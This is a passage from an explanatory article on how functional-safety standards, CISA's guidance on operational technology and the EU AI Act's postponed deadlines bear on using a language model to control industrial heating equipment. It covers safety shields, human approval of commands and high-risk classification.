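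The table of recorded answers is more likely to qualify as Class I than the model that produced it, because engineers can inspect the whole table and test it like other software.

TR 5469 sets no requirements, but its successor, the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, will. *Artificial intelligence*, the project page for Part 1 from the German standards body DIN, describes requirements for use alongside existing functional-safety standards. Part 3, which contains examples, is at an earlier stage. Its ISO/IEC entry, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, lists it as a committee draft whose comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

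### The agencies' advice on language models

The guidance from CISA and its partners, dated 3 December 2025, concerns *operational technology*, the computers that monitor and control physical processes. The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these systems, because AI may be unreliable and can fabricate information. They place typical uses of language models in business networks, several layers above the controllers.

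The agencies also recommend limiting active control by AI without a human in the loop, which counts against direct control by the language model even if a shield enforces the 165 °C limit. On a narrow reading of the guidance, the shield makes the safety decision and the model only chooses among safe commands, but the model would still be controlling the heater. With 40-second steps, someone would have to approve 2,160 heater commands a day. Approving an occasional change of threshold is realistic, so tuning fits the guidance much better.

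Human approval also has limits. TR 5469 gives the example of a driver who takes over from a cautious automated car without realizing there is black ice on the road. In addition to human approval, CISA and its partners want plant owners to log the AI's inputs and outputs, define thresholds for returning to non-AI control, and keep a way to revert to conventional automation or manual operation. They describe these measures as voluntary.

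### Binding law in the European Union

IEC 61508 is also voluntary unless a contract or a sector's regulations require it. The EU's AI Act is binding law, and it requires risk management, record-keeping and human oversight, among other things, for high-risk systems.

The EU AI Act's duties for systems listed in its Annex III were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July, entered into force on 27 July and postponed these duties to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. For AI embedded in products that EU safety legislation already covers, such as lifts, the duties begin on 2 August 2028, according to CADE Project's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union*. The law firm Freshfields points out that the technical standards companies need to demonstrate compliance weren't going to be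 ready by the original date.

Whether a controller is high-risk depends largely on whether it is a *safety component*. The original 2024 Act defines this as a component that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. Annex III covers safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A language model that controls pressure in a district-heating network could therefore qualify even if nobody calls it a safety system. A factory oven isn't on that list, but it could still fall under the product rules if the AI is a safety component and the product needs an outside assessment. Companies should check these definitions against the amended text.

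An independent shield might change the classification, because a wrong command from the model would no longer endanger anyone. That argument is plausible, but a company would take a legal risk by relying on it before regulators or courts have considered it.

The rules for machinery are less clear. CADE Project and Freshfields list machinery among the products with the 2028 date, but AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* reports that the provisional deal in May exempted AI in machinery from regulation under both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. The final Omnibus does amend the Machinery Regulation, so a manufacturer of industrial ovens should check whether its duties fall there before planning around August 2028.
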